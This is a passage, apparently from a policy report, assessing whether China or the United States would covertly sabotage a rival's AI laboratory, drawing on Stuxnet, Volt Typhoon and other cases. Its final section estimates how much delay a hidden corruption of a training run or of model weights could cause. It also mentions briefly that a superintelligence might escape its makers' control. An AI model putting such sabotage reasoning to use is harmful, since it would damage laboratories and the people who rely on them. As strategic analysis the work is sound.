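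The purges reached the cyber units late. In February Lin and colleagues wrote that Xi had spared the Cyberspace Force's leaders. That month the legislature removed Li Wei, the Information Support Force's political commissar, and eight other officers (named in Anadolu Agency's *China removes 9 senior military officials from national legislature* (2026)). On 26 June it also removed Zhang Minghua of the Cyberspace Force. The official notice gave no reason, according to CNA's *China strips generals, ex-financial regulator, politburo member of lawmaker posts*. Losing a seat doesn't prove that an officer did wrong or has lost his command.

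Fear probably makes officers less willing to propose something as risky as sabotaging an American company. If the United States discovered the attack and retaliated, the officer who suggested it would be easy to blame. But Lin and colleagues cite some experts who think the PLA might become more aggressive to show that it can still do its job.

So far the purges seem to have slowed complicated operations more than routine ones. In 2024 the PLA began two large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of actions by Taiwan that Beijing disliked. In 2025, after Xi had removed several of the commanders responsible for them, it took 19 days to start one in April and 12 days to start another in December. Smaller daily operations continued. If cyber work follows the same pattern, spying would continue much as before, but a carefully timed attack on a laboratory would be harder to organise.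 However, this inference is based on exercises with ships and aircraft, and a small team of hackers needs much less coordination.

The purges also change who might stop an attack. Wuthnow observes that Xi can give the military only part of his time and that the commission lacks technical expertise, so the new forces could become small "fiefdoms" that hide embarrassing news from him. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute adds that the latest investigations isolate Xi from military advice. An American president who proposed sabotaging a laboratory would hear objections from diplomats, lawyers and spies. Xi might hear fewer, and no career operational commander sits on the commission to tell him if a plan wouldn't work. A Chinese cyber command is therefore less likely than an American one either to press for sabotage or to talk its leader out of it.

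The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, has its own reason to object to an attack, since it could lose a source as a result. Outsiders don't know how the ministry raises such objections with the PLA, or whether it has to. The two organisations report to Xi through different channels, and he may be the only person who could make them cooperate on an operation that needed both.

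### The public record

American officials revealed in 2024 that hackers known as Salt Typhoon had spent months inside the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other telephone companies. They took the call records of more than a million people, mostly around Washington, and listened to some calls by people in politics. They also reached the systems that phone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, so China could have learned which of its spies the FBI was watching. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries linked the campaign to three Chinese companies that supplied both the Ministry of State Security and the PLA, which suggests that China's civilian and military hacking are less separate than its formal organisation implies.

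Salt Typhoon was espionage, because it left the phone networks working. Similar access to phone networks could identify the engineers who run an AI laboratory's training cluster and the suppliers who call them, and perhaps reveal which of them had debts or was thinking of leaving. A spy would need this information first, though it would also help a saboteur.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that Microsoft disclosed in May 2023, is more alarming. China Brief says analysts suspect the PLA of running it. In February 2024 American agencies said the hackers had got into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept some of that access for at least five years. They used administrative tools already on the machines instead of malware, so their activity looked like normal maintenance. The victims included small utilities with few secrets worth stealing.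 The agencies concluded with high confidence that China was pre-positioning itself to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

Two of the possible attacks they described matter for AI: interfering with the air conditioning in server rooms, and disrupting power and water controls. Data centres need cooling, power and water. But shutting down a regional power supply would also hit homes and hospitals, and would make it obvious that there had been an attack. This access is more useful for causing disruption in a war than for making a training run fail covertly.

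The likely purpose of the access is also a reason not to use it against an AI programme. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning over Taiwan. China publicly denies responsibility. If the Americans understood correctly, attacking a laboratory would mean losing some of the access that China was keeping for an invasion of Taiwan, so its leaders would have to want to delay the AI programme more than they wanted to keep that access.

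Publicly known destructive sabotage by China is rare, and the best-known cases are doubtful or minor:

- In March 2015 somebody used equipment on China's internet backbone to flood GitHub with traffic for several days. The site was hosting tools for getting around Chinese censorship. It recovered, and nothing broke.
- In May 2020 malware disrupted payments at petrol stations run by Taiwan's state oil company. Taiwanese investigators blamed a group with links to Chinese hackers, though such groups also commit crimes for profit.
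- Mumbai lost power for several hours in October 2020. Recorded Future, an American security company, later found Chinese malware in India's electricity network but couldn't connect it to the blackout, and India's power minister blamed human error.

This record is decent evidence that China usually keeps the access it gains. It is weaker evidence of what China would do if its leaders believed that an American company was about to finish a superintelligence, because they have probably never believed that yet. The record would also be missing any clandestine sabotage that succeeded.

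Judging by these cases, China would have difficulty sabotaging an AI project because the relevant experience is split between two groups of hackers. Those with a record of stealing from technology companies work mostly for civilian intelligence, while those with a known route into power and water systems probably work for the military. Corrupting a model's saved copies would require the first group's access and some of the second group's willingness to cause damage.

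### What Beijing says

Chinese institutions accuse the United States of much the same conduct. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable model had just become famous, limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks. Chinese state media quoted a security company that had traced attacks to internet addresses in the United States. The case was unsolved, and attackers routinely use other people's computers, so an American address is weak evidence of who was behind the attack. The incident is one of the few public cases of anyone disrupting an AI company's service.

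Chinese officials made the more formal accusations. In April 2025 police in Harbin accused three named people of working for the NSA and hacking the Asian Winter Games, and said energy, transport and water systems in the province had also been attacked. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time for communications, finance and the power grid. It said the Americans had used 42 hacking tools and tried to prepare a way to sabotage the timing system later. Outsiders can't check either claim. If Chinese leaders believe the ministry's claim, they think the United States is already doing to them what it accuses Volt Typhoon of doing.

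Global Times, owned by the party's main newspaper, attacked the CNAS report by Jacob Stokes and his colleagues in September 2026. Its editorial called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and promised that China "will not let this fantasy succeed". It warned that the digital order would collapse once governments could label any country's power grids, chip plants or communications hubs a strategic threat. That worry is reasonable, and American water companies may share it after the Volt Typhoon intrusions.

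The editorial is state commentary and doesn't commit the government to anything. It is about bombing data centres rather than hacking them, so it is no evidence of how China would respond to covert sabotage. The anger may help Beijing argue for international cooperation on AI, which the editorial also recommends.

Laws are better evidence of what the state can demand than of what it intends. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so an engineer or a cloud company would find it hard to refuse a request for help. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 came up for revision in 2026. Under the 2010 text, the legislature's standing committee can order mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, and the authorities can then requisition civilian property. Beijing could plausibly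 use such powers to take over private data centres in a war. But the law covers what the state may take at home, and neither permits nor forbids sabotaging a laboratory abroad. The state would also be unlikely to begin a covert operation with a public mobilisation order.

### Why stealing usually pays better

Suppose China is six months behind and its hackers get into the leading American laboratory. If they ruin a training run and delay the Americans by four months, China is still two months behind and has probably lost its access. If they copy the finished model instead, China has it that day. The laboratory will go on to build a better one, but hackers who remain unnoticed may be able to steal that too.

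A follower also benefits from the leader's progress through legal or semi-legal means. It can read published research, hire people who worked on earlier models, and use distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These were companies rather than spies, and distillation copies only some of a model's abilities. Still, a Chinese laboratory that learns from American models would damage its own source of material if it helped to sabotage them.

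Insiders can also steal technical files. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was setting up a company in China. He had copied them to a personal account. The case shows that such theft may require little hacking, though it doesn't show that Beijing directed Ding's theft.

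Chips are the main thing China needs for AI that it can't steal by hacking. It can still buy some, but those sales depend on a political truce that an exposed attack on an American laboratory would probably end. Each shipment China still hopes to receive is therefore a small reason for restraint, and that reason would disappear if Washington stopped all sales.

CNAS's advice that Washington prepare to steal Chinese AGI technology suggests that the United States might also prefer theft if it were behind.

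### When sabotage would pay better

Stealing an AI model is much less useful without enough chips to run it. Suppose an American laboratory has a model that can do a researcher's work and enough chips to run a million copies. If China steals the model but can run only 100,000 copies, it will have a tenth as many AI researchers and will immediately start falling behind again. China might then gain more from slowing the American copies than from running its own. The limits on renting chips that Washington introduced in November 2026 strengthen this incentive for sabotage, a drawback that supporters of such limits seldom discuss.

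Security aimed mainly at preventing theft could also make sabotage the easier option for China. A large model's weights may fill a terabyte, and a laboratory can restrict how much data leaves its network. At one gigabyte a day, stealing the weights would take nearly three years. Sabotage requires only a small amount of data to enter the network, so a laboratory would have to protect the integrity of its files as well as their secrecy.

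China would give up little by using its access for sabotage if Beijing thought the race would end within weeks, or if American defenders were about to remove the hackers anyway. The danger is greatest if China's leaders also believe that second place is worthless, a belief that *Superintelligence Strategy* attributes to all great powers.

Chinese leaders might also fear the technology itself. If they thought an American superintelligence was likely to escape its makers' control, stealing a copy would add a second dangerous system without making the first any safer. But nothing in Beijing's public reaction to the CNAS report suggests that it would prefer nobody to have superintelligence.

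A war over Taiwan would remove most of China's remaining restraint. China would already be using its access to American infrastructure, and the power supply to a large data centre would be one target among many. Beijing might also sabotage an American laboratory because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that the Americans had sabotaged one of its own. Politico's report on the Technology Support Office would make that easier to believe after an unexplained failure in Hangzhou. One attack would be part of a war and the other a reprisal, so neither would be a first preventive step.

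In peacetime, Chinese sabotage may be most likely to follow a successful theft. Once hackers have copied a laboratory's models and training code, they would lose less intelligence if corrupting the originals ended their access. The theft could bring China level with its rival, and the sabotage could then put it ahead.

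## Stuxnet and other sabotage of weapons programmes

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz is the closest precedent for cyber sabotage of a rival's AI programme. American and Israeli leaders reportedly turned to it while they were considering whether to bomb the plant. By the more credible estimates, it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years at most, and the two countries still bombed Natanz in June 2025.

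### The decision to sabotage Natanz

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) traced the operation to 2006, when Iran resumed enriching uranium at Natanz. Enrichment uses fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can produce lightly enriched uranium for power stations and highly enriched uranium for bombs. Vice-President Dick Cheney urged George W. Bush to consider air strikes. Officials studied the idea several times and concluded that bombing would inflame a region already at war, with uncertain results.

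The alternatives also looked poor. European governments disagreed about sanctions, and Bush had little credibility on other countries' nuclear plans after being wrong about Iraq's. For years the CIA had slipped faulty parts and designs into Iran's supply chain, including power supplies rigged to blow up, with little effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit inside Strategic Command, then joined intelligence officials in proposing a worm that would take over the plant's control computers. One participant told Sanger that the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears". Bush was sceptical but authorised the worm because he had no better option.

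The NSA wrote the worm with Unit 8200, part of Israel's military. The Israelis knew a great deal about Natanz, and the Americans also wanted them closely involved so that they would see the sabotage working and put off an air strike of their own. The Americans tested the worm on centrifuges of the same design as Iran's, which Libya had given up in 2003. Towards the end of Bush's term, the wreckage of one test centrifuge lay on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

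*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) gives the CIA overall responsibility for the operation, code-named Olympic Games, and lists Cyber Command among the agencies involved under Bush. But the Pentagon didn't order Cyber Command's creation until June 2009, five months after Bush left office. So the best-known act of cyber sabotage can't be an example of a cyber command pushing for sabotage. A general with a new cyber unit did help propose the operation, much as the theory of offensive bias would predict. But he proposed it with intelligence officials, as a milder option than the one the vice-president wanted.

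Bush advised Barack Obama to keep the programme going, and Obama authorised its next steps. He told aides that if it failed there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, and Israel might attack. In the summer of 2010, the worm turned up on computers around the world. "Should we shut this thing down?" Obama asked. His advisers couldn't tell him how much the Iranians knew, but they had evidence that the worm was still causing damage, and he let the attacks continue. Exposure may have made that decision easier, because stopping would have preserved little if Iran was about to find the worm anyway.

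This account of the decision comes entirely from journalism. Sanger spent 18 months interviewing current and former American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom let him use their names. The Washington Post also named the United States and Israel that week, as Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) recorded. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

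The engineers who took the worm apart couldn't establish who had written it, but they could work out what it was meant to do. They also cast doubt on part of the officials' account. Sanger's sources said a programming error had let the worm escape, and Joe Biden, then vice-president, blamed the Israelis. The later version was designed to copy itself from machine to machine, because its makers needed it to reach computers they couldn't get at directly, though they may not have meant it to spread so far.

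### From slow wear to a noisier attack

Ralph Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* is the fullest technical account of Stuxnet. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, found that the malware contained two quite different attacks.

The earlier version, Stuxnet 0.5, raised the gas pressure inside some of the centrifuges, straining their rotors so that they would wear out early. Operators in the control room saw normal readings throughout. This version was apparently active by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that tracks nuclear programmes. It attacked only a third of the machines in the first part of the plant, which could have damaged many of them without making the operators suspicious.

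Sanger's sources say the failures mystified Iranian engineers, and that the attackers expected them to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. According to the sources, when a few centrifuges failed, the engineers shut down whole groups of 164 to search every machine for sabotage, and Iran fired staff. Some of the delay therefore came from the Iranians' own reaction.

The later version, which appeared in 2009, drove the rotors about a third faster than normal for 15 minutes and, roughly a month later, slowed them almost to a standstill before speeding them up again. This attack was simpler and much easier to notice, since plant staff could have heard it if they had taken off their ear protection. The malware also carried an expensive collection of tools for breaking into Windows computers, which made it look remarkable to anyone who examined it. A Belarusian antivirus company found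 it in 2010.

The code shows that the attackers changed their method, but people can only guess why. Langner infers that they had stopped worrying much about discovery. He suggests that a small group of specialists had lost control of the operation to more senior people, who saw it as a trial of a new kind of weapon and perhaps as a way to show what the United States could do. If he is right, Stuxnet is a good example of an organisation becoming attached to a capability for its own sake. But he also offers a more mundane explanation, that the attackers could no longer get the first version onto the right computers and needed one that could spread by itself. One of Obama's briefers thought the Israelis had modified the worm.

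The early version also illustrates a limit on covert sabotage. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden can do only as much damage as the victim might put down to bad luck. Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but took great care not to, because Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that this limit still allowed a fair amount of damage. Langner doubts that more destruction would have gained much, since Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and could build more. Pakistan lost some 4,000 centrifuges in a 1981 earthquake and still developed nuclear weapons.

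### What the inspectors counted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspected Natanz and reported every quarter on how many centrifuges the plant held. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used these reports, which don't depend on anonymous officials, to estimate the damage.

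In November 2009 the plant had 8,692 centrifuges installed, its highest number up to then. In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, or 11.5 per cent. Officials close to the IAEA put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year, which for a plant of that size is about 870 machines, or a little under 220 a quarter. If Iran lost the 1,000 in a single quarter, they were breaking at more than four times the normal rate.

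Sanger's sources describe the loss of just under 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, but they date it to the summer of 2010, after the worm had escaped. The inspectors' figures fit the earlier date better. They contain no comparable drop in the second half of 2010, though Iran might have replaced a second batch too quickly for the loss to show up between reports. More probably, there was one big loss and the officials misremembered when it happened.

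Many of the installed centrifuges weren't enriching uranium at any given time. Iran ran them in groups of 164, called cascades, and Albright and colleagues list how many cascades were working. Multiplying by 164, and assuming that the first part of the plant was running fully until early 2010, gives these approximate totals:

| IAEA report | Centrifuges enriching uranium |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | 4,920 |
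| August 2009 | 4,592 |
| November 2009 | 3,936 |
| February 2010 | 3,772 |
| November 2010 | about 4,800 |

The number of working centrifuges in Iran fell by almost a quarter in eight months and didn't return to roughly its earlier level until November 2010. Iran kept installing centrifuges for part of that time but couldn't get more of them to work.

The plant made enriched uranium significantly faster between November 2009 and February 2010, while it was losing centrifuges, and Albright and colleagues found that it kept up the new rate for months. The remaining machines were evidently running better, or Iran was running them harder. They also used more raw uranium for each kilogram of product and produced far less than their design allowed. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew nearly tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

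It isn't certain that Stuxnet broke the 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues thought this was a reasonable explanation because the worm's settings match the normal speed of Iran's machines and its upper speed is close to the speed at which their rotors would fly apart. But they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers the worm targeted, and a batch of badly made centrifuges could have failed on its own. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted only that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

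### How long a delay

Warrick (2011), in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack*, reported that Iran soon replaced the centrifuges it had lost with hundreds of new ones, despite sanctions that barred it from buying nuclear equipment. He quoted a draft assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, which said the worm had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

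Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went further. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, called the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought that Iran might even have benefited. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes her conclusion that "there was no setback during that period", alongside a much larger estimate from the security company Kaspersky Lab. The estimates vary widely:

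| Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Kaspersky Lab, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine | possibly five years or more |
| Obama administration officials, reported by Sanger | 18 months to two years |
| Langner | about two years |
| Institute for Science and International Security, quoted by Warrick | slower expansion in 2010, no delay in stockpiling |
| Barzashka | none visible in the inspectors' data |

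Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Barzashka compares the plant with its own past, and by that standard it kept improving. But a delay is measured against what Iran would have achieved without the worm, and she concedes that growth might have been faster without it. The number of working centrifuges was about the same in November 2010 as it had been 17 months earlier. If Iran would otherwise have kept adding them, the delay was about 17 months, which is close to the lower official estimate. This is the largest delay that can reasonably be attributed to the worm, because it assumes the worm caused every problem Iran had in those months.

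Israeli officials' public forecasts moved by less. In June 2009 Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told a parliamentary committee that Iran could have a bomb by 2014. When he retired in January 2011, he said it would not have one before 2015. The change of about a year is consistent with a modest delay from Stuxnet, but the later forecast also reflected sanctions, earlier sabotage and the killing of Iranian scientists.

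Delaying Iran's centrifuges also did not necessarily delay a bomb. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had suspended most of its work on designing a weapon in 2003, so it might not have been about to build one. Barzashka, quoted by the Indian news site Firstpost, argues that a cyber attack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun producing weapons-grade material. In 2009 it had not, and it had years to repair the damage. An attacker would therefore gain most by waiting until the rival was nearly finished. But the attacker could lose its access while waiting, and by then it might not trust anything as uncertain as a worm.

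Her claim that Stuxnet helped Iran is weaker. She argues that it taught the Iranians to protect their plants and let them make progress quietly while others thought the programme was crippled. Both could be true, but the engineers would still have lost the months they spent hunting for faults. The inspectors' data can't show whether the lessons outweighed the lost time.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the American political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that a weapon like Stuxnet was so complicated to build that only strong states were likely to manage it, and that even they gained only a little extra power over weaker ones. Many people had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, taking the worm as proof that computers would let weak states cripple strong ones cheaply and anonymously. At Natanz, two of the world's most capable intelligence services had inside knowledge,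 people who could carry the worm in, and a copy of the equipment to practise on.

Lindsay also argued that cyber attack is most attractive when deterrence is working, because a state that fears the consequences of open force looks for something milder. This gives the sabotage-first view some support, since the United States and China have much more to fear from a war with each other than the United States had to fear from one with Iran. But each would also be attacking a strong state, against which Lindsay would expect poorer results.

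In a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective. Sabotaging machinery is often more expensive than preventing the sabotage. But she also estimated that each side valued success at about a hundred times what it spent, so cost probably had little influence on the decision. Cost would matter even less to a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to determine its future.

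Brandon Valeriano, reviewing Slayton's work for the scholarly forum ISSF, objected to drawing any general conclusions from Stuxnet, because it is probably an outlier. States seldom put so many resources into a destructive cyber attack. His objection applies equally to people who cite Stuxnet as proof that sabotage works.

Aanonsen's reassessment examines the belief that Stuxnet was useful, not whether it was. Aanonsen argues that scholars, journalists and officials generalised from one operation to the idea that cyber attack is an option between diplomacy and war, and that governments then spent money and wrote policy as if the idea were established. Langner similarly thinks that Stuxnet's most important effects were in Washington and at Fort Meade, where enthusiasm for such weapons grew. Neither argument establishes how many months Iran lost, but they suggest that a future president would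 hear about sabotage early in any discussion of a rival's AI programme, since officials already think of it as the thing to try before bombing, whatever its record.

### North Korea

By 2012, according to Sanger, some American officials were asking why nobody had used the same techniques more aggressively against North Korea. A likely answer came in May 2015, when Joseph Menn of Reuters reported that the United States had tried at about the same time as Stuxnet and failed.

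Menn's sources, all anonymous, included people who had worked in American intelligence. One said the developers had made a related worm that would activate when it found Korean-language settings on a computer. Another said the NSA-led operation never reached the weapons programme's central machines because North Korea was too secretive and its communications too isolated. The country had tested nuclear bombs in 2006 and 2009, and tested four more between 2013 and 2017.

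Iran's plant at Natanz was also disconnected from the internet, but it depended on foreign equipment, and its engineers and contractors carried laptops and memory sticks in and out. One of them could bring in the worm without knowing it. North Korea let in fewer foreigners and had much less of the country connected to any network. The American side had largely the same expertise in both cases, so access seems to have made the difference. The first question in predicting whether a state would sabotage an AI laboratory is probably whether that state already has spies inside it.

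Missiles may have been a better target. In March 2017 Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, hoping to make test launches fail in their first seconds. Many launches did fail, and the Musudan, a missile meant to reach the American base on Guam, failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016.

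Supporters of the sabotage programme believed it had added several years to the time North Korea needed to build a missile that could reach American cities. Sceptics replied that new missiles often blow up, and that bad manufacturing or incompetence could explain the failures. The Musudan missile failed in seven of eight tests, which looks suspicious, but it was a difficult design that North Korea had rushed into testing. Doubt about the cause protects the government behind the sabotage, but also leaves that government unsure whether the sabotage is working.

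Whatever caused the Musudan failures, they delayed North Korea only briefly. It moved to missiles with a different engine, flew one successfully in May 2017 and tested its first intercontinental missile that July. If American hackers did spoil the Musudan tests, they may have helped persuade Kim Jong Un to replace a bad missile with a better one.

### From sabotage to bombing in Iran

Stuxnet was supposed to make an Israeli air strike unnecessary, or at least delay one. No strike came for 15 years, but Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister at the time, gave reasons other than Stuxnet in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015. He said that he and Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, had wanted to attack in 2010, 2011 and 2012. The head of the army told them in 2010 that it wasn't ready, two ministers had doubts in 2011, and in 2012 the timing clashed with a joint exercise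 with the Americans.

Barak had his own reputation to think of, and broken centrifuges may well have made the doubters feel that there was no hurry. But his account suggests that the sabotage didn't satisfy the two men who most wanted to bomb, although their government had helped carry it out. Assassins also killed at least four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. For Israel, cyber sabotage was part of a violent campaign rather than a gentler step before it. Lindsay has since taken a similar view, describing the worm in a talk at the Hertie School in Berlin as one thread in about two decades of secret campaigns.

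The agreement that Iran signed with six powers in July 2015 set its nuclear programme back far more than Stuxnet had. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, a reduction 13 times the number that Stuxnet is thought to have broken. It also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium, which Stuxnet had not touched, from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300. Sanger and Kim Zetter, two journalists whom Aanonsen cites, have argued that Stuxnet helped to bring Iran to the talks, whereas Barzashka thought it made a diplomatic solution harder. Sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, and the election of a president who promised to end them, seem more likely to have brought Iran to the talks than a worm it had removed years before.

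Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, Iran started to exceed its limits the following year, and sabotage resumed. This time it was mostly physical:

- In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. A Middle Eastern intelligence official told the New York Times that Israel had planted a bomb.
- In April 2021 the underground plant lost power. Aanonsen lists this as an Israeli cyber operation, as some early Israeli reports did, but the New York Times reported that a large explosion had destroyed the plant's internal power supply. Intelligence officials told the paper that Iran might need nine months to restore production.

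Two days after the 2021 attack, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet and close to the 90 per cent used in weapons, and it began within the week. The attackers had destroyed machines, but they had also given Iran's leaders a reason, or an excuse, to use the remaining ones more dangerously. The saboteurs had also gone back to explosives. Iran had learned to look for another Stuxnet, and planting a bomb beside a power cable requires less knowledge of the plant's software than writing malware does.

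Israel began overt air strikes on Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American bombers hit the underground enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and a submarine fired missiles at a third site. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. An early assessment leaked from the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. A Pentagon spokesman later put it at one to two years, and probably closer to two.

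Officials had claimed almost the same delay for Stuxnet as for the bombing of Iran. Both estimates are uncertain and came from governments with a reason to overstate the delay. But the bombing doesn't appear to have delayed the programme much longer than Stuxnet did, and it killed people and began a war. It didn't settle the matter either, since the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

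The American scholars Healey and Jervis, whose work Aanonsen reviews, use "pressure release" to mean that a cyber attack can satisfy leaders who feel they have to act and so keep them from doing something worse. This describes Bush's position in 2006 quite well, and perhaps Trump's in June 2019. But the relief is temporary if the cause of the pressure remains, and Iran still wanted to enrich uranium, which Israel still thought intolerable. Bush and Obama used sabotage in place of force, and each left office without bombing Iran. Sabotage only postponed the use of force between the countries, however, and by 2025 cyber attacks were supporting bombing raids instead of replacing them.

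Israel had followed sabotage with an air strike once before. In April 1979 an explosion in a French warehouse damaged parts of the Osirak reactor before they could reach Iraq, and most people suspected Israel. The repairs delayed the project by some months, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981.

In the spring of 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel bombed it that September, with no known attempt at sabotage first. The reactor seemed close to starting up, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material, so there was no time for a slower method. Stuxnet had taken at least a year from proposal to first attack, even with the spies' existing knowledge of Natanz. If a government without access to a rival's systems learned that the rival was three months from a decisive lead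 in AI, its position would be closer to Israel's in 2007 than to Bush's in 2006.

### The operations nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample of sabotage, because the public learns about an operation only if somebody finds it or talks about it. For example, somebody uploaded part of the early, quiet version of Stuxnet to an online virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Researchers identified it years later, mainly because its developers had left parts of it in the noisier version that followed. Langner thinks it might never have come to light without this carelessness. Historians would then not have counted the centrifuge failures at Natanz between 2007 and 2009 as the result of a cyber attack.

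Successful sabotage that stays hidden is missing from the public record, which makes the method look rarer and less effective than it is. Failures are missing too. The failed operation against North Korea stayed secret for about five years and became public only because a few people talked to a reporter, and operations that fail earlier leave even less to report. If most attempts never reach their targets, judging by Stuxnet makes sabotage look more promising than it is. A former intelligence official told Sanger, "We've considered a lot more attacks than we have gone ahead with", and nobody outside government can say what became of those ideas.

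The two gaps distort the record in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They also probably differ in size between targets. Nobody publishes a quarterly count of an AI laboratory's failed training runs, whereas inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges every three months and published the results, so outsiders could at least see that something had gone wrong.

The order of steps is easier to judge than their effect, since an air strike is hard to hide. In Iran and Iraq, covert sabotage came years before open bombing. An undiscovered sabotage attempt on the Syrian reactor would make that case fit the same pattern, and no undiscovered operation could reverse the order in Iran or Iraq. But these are all programmes that states went on to attack openly, and all belonged to much weaker countries. The most useful evidence about the United States and China would come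 from cases in which a government considered sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival but decided to keep spying instead. Such a decision leaves no physical evidence, and the officials who made it rarely have any reason to tell a reporter.

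## How far sabotage could delay an AI programme

One act of covert sabotage would probably delay an AI laboratory by a few hours to a few weeks. On recent scores, the United States leads China by more than four months, and the two best American companies are only about three weeks apart. A Chinese saboteur would therefore have to delay at least two companies for months to put China ahead. An attacker could cause longer delays by destroying chips or buildings, but that is hard to do in secret.

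### An AI laboratory compared with Natanz

Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years at most. A similar attack on an AI laboratory might cause a longer delay or a much shorter one, depending on what the attacker damaged.

Chips are harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran built its own centrifuges and had thousands in reserve, whereas a laboratory buys its chips from a handful of suppliers. Export controls might stop a Chinese laboratory from replacing the chips it had lost, so the same damage would probably delay it for longer than an American laboratory, which could order or rent more.

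A single attack would also reach less of the programme. In 2009 Iran enriched uranium at one site, whereas competing companies run the frontier data centres in the United States and China. Intruders with full access to one company's network would still have to break into each of the others separately.

Sabotage causes a shorter delay when it destroys files than when it destroys machines. Iran had to replace its broken centrifuges, but engineers can restore a saved model in hours if the chips still work. However, a model is much harder to check than uranium, because nobody can read through billions of weights and confirm that they are right, as an inspector can by measuring how enriched a cylinder of gas is.

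A laboratory that finds an intruder may distrust files that the intruder never touched. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting its own models with sensitive work. A false claim would take very little effort, but it would work only on a laboratory that couldn't rule it out.

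The attacker would struggle to tell how much delay it had caused, because outsiders usually learn about a model only when the company releases it. If the sabotage had ended its access to the rival's systems, the attacker might not know whether it had gained a week or three months, or whether it needed to attack again.

Engineers and researchers keep their knowledge after sabotage. Iranian engineers still knew how to build centrifuges, and researchers who lose a training run still know how they set it up. The researchers also know about problems that the sabotage didn't cause, so their second attempt may go better than the first.

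### What one attack would cost

Training runs often stop without sabotage. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. It still spent more than 90 per cent of that time on useful training, so it lost less than 20 minutes per interruption on average.

Laboratories publish few such figures for their newest models, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a training run should take 90 days, and the engineers save a copy of the model every six hours and need a day to restart after a serious stoppage. If an intruder brings the run to an obvious halt, the laboratory loses about three hours of work on average and then spends a day restarting.

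A hidden fault causes a longer delay than an obvious one. If the intruder starts corrupting the run on day 30 and the engineers don't notice until day 51, they can't trust any copy saved in those 21 days. They go back to the one from day 30 and lose three weeks, plus the time spent looking for the cause. If they can't tell when the fault began, they may go back to day 10 or start again. In the worst case, they find the fault on the last day and throw away all 90 days of training.

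The total time lost is the time from the start of the fault to its discovery, plus the time needed to investigate and restart. An attacker would want the fault to go undiscovered for as long as possible, but more damaging faults are easier to notice. A fault that made training only 5 per cent less productive might go unnoticed for the whole run and would delay the laboratory by four and a half days.

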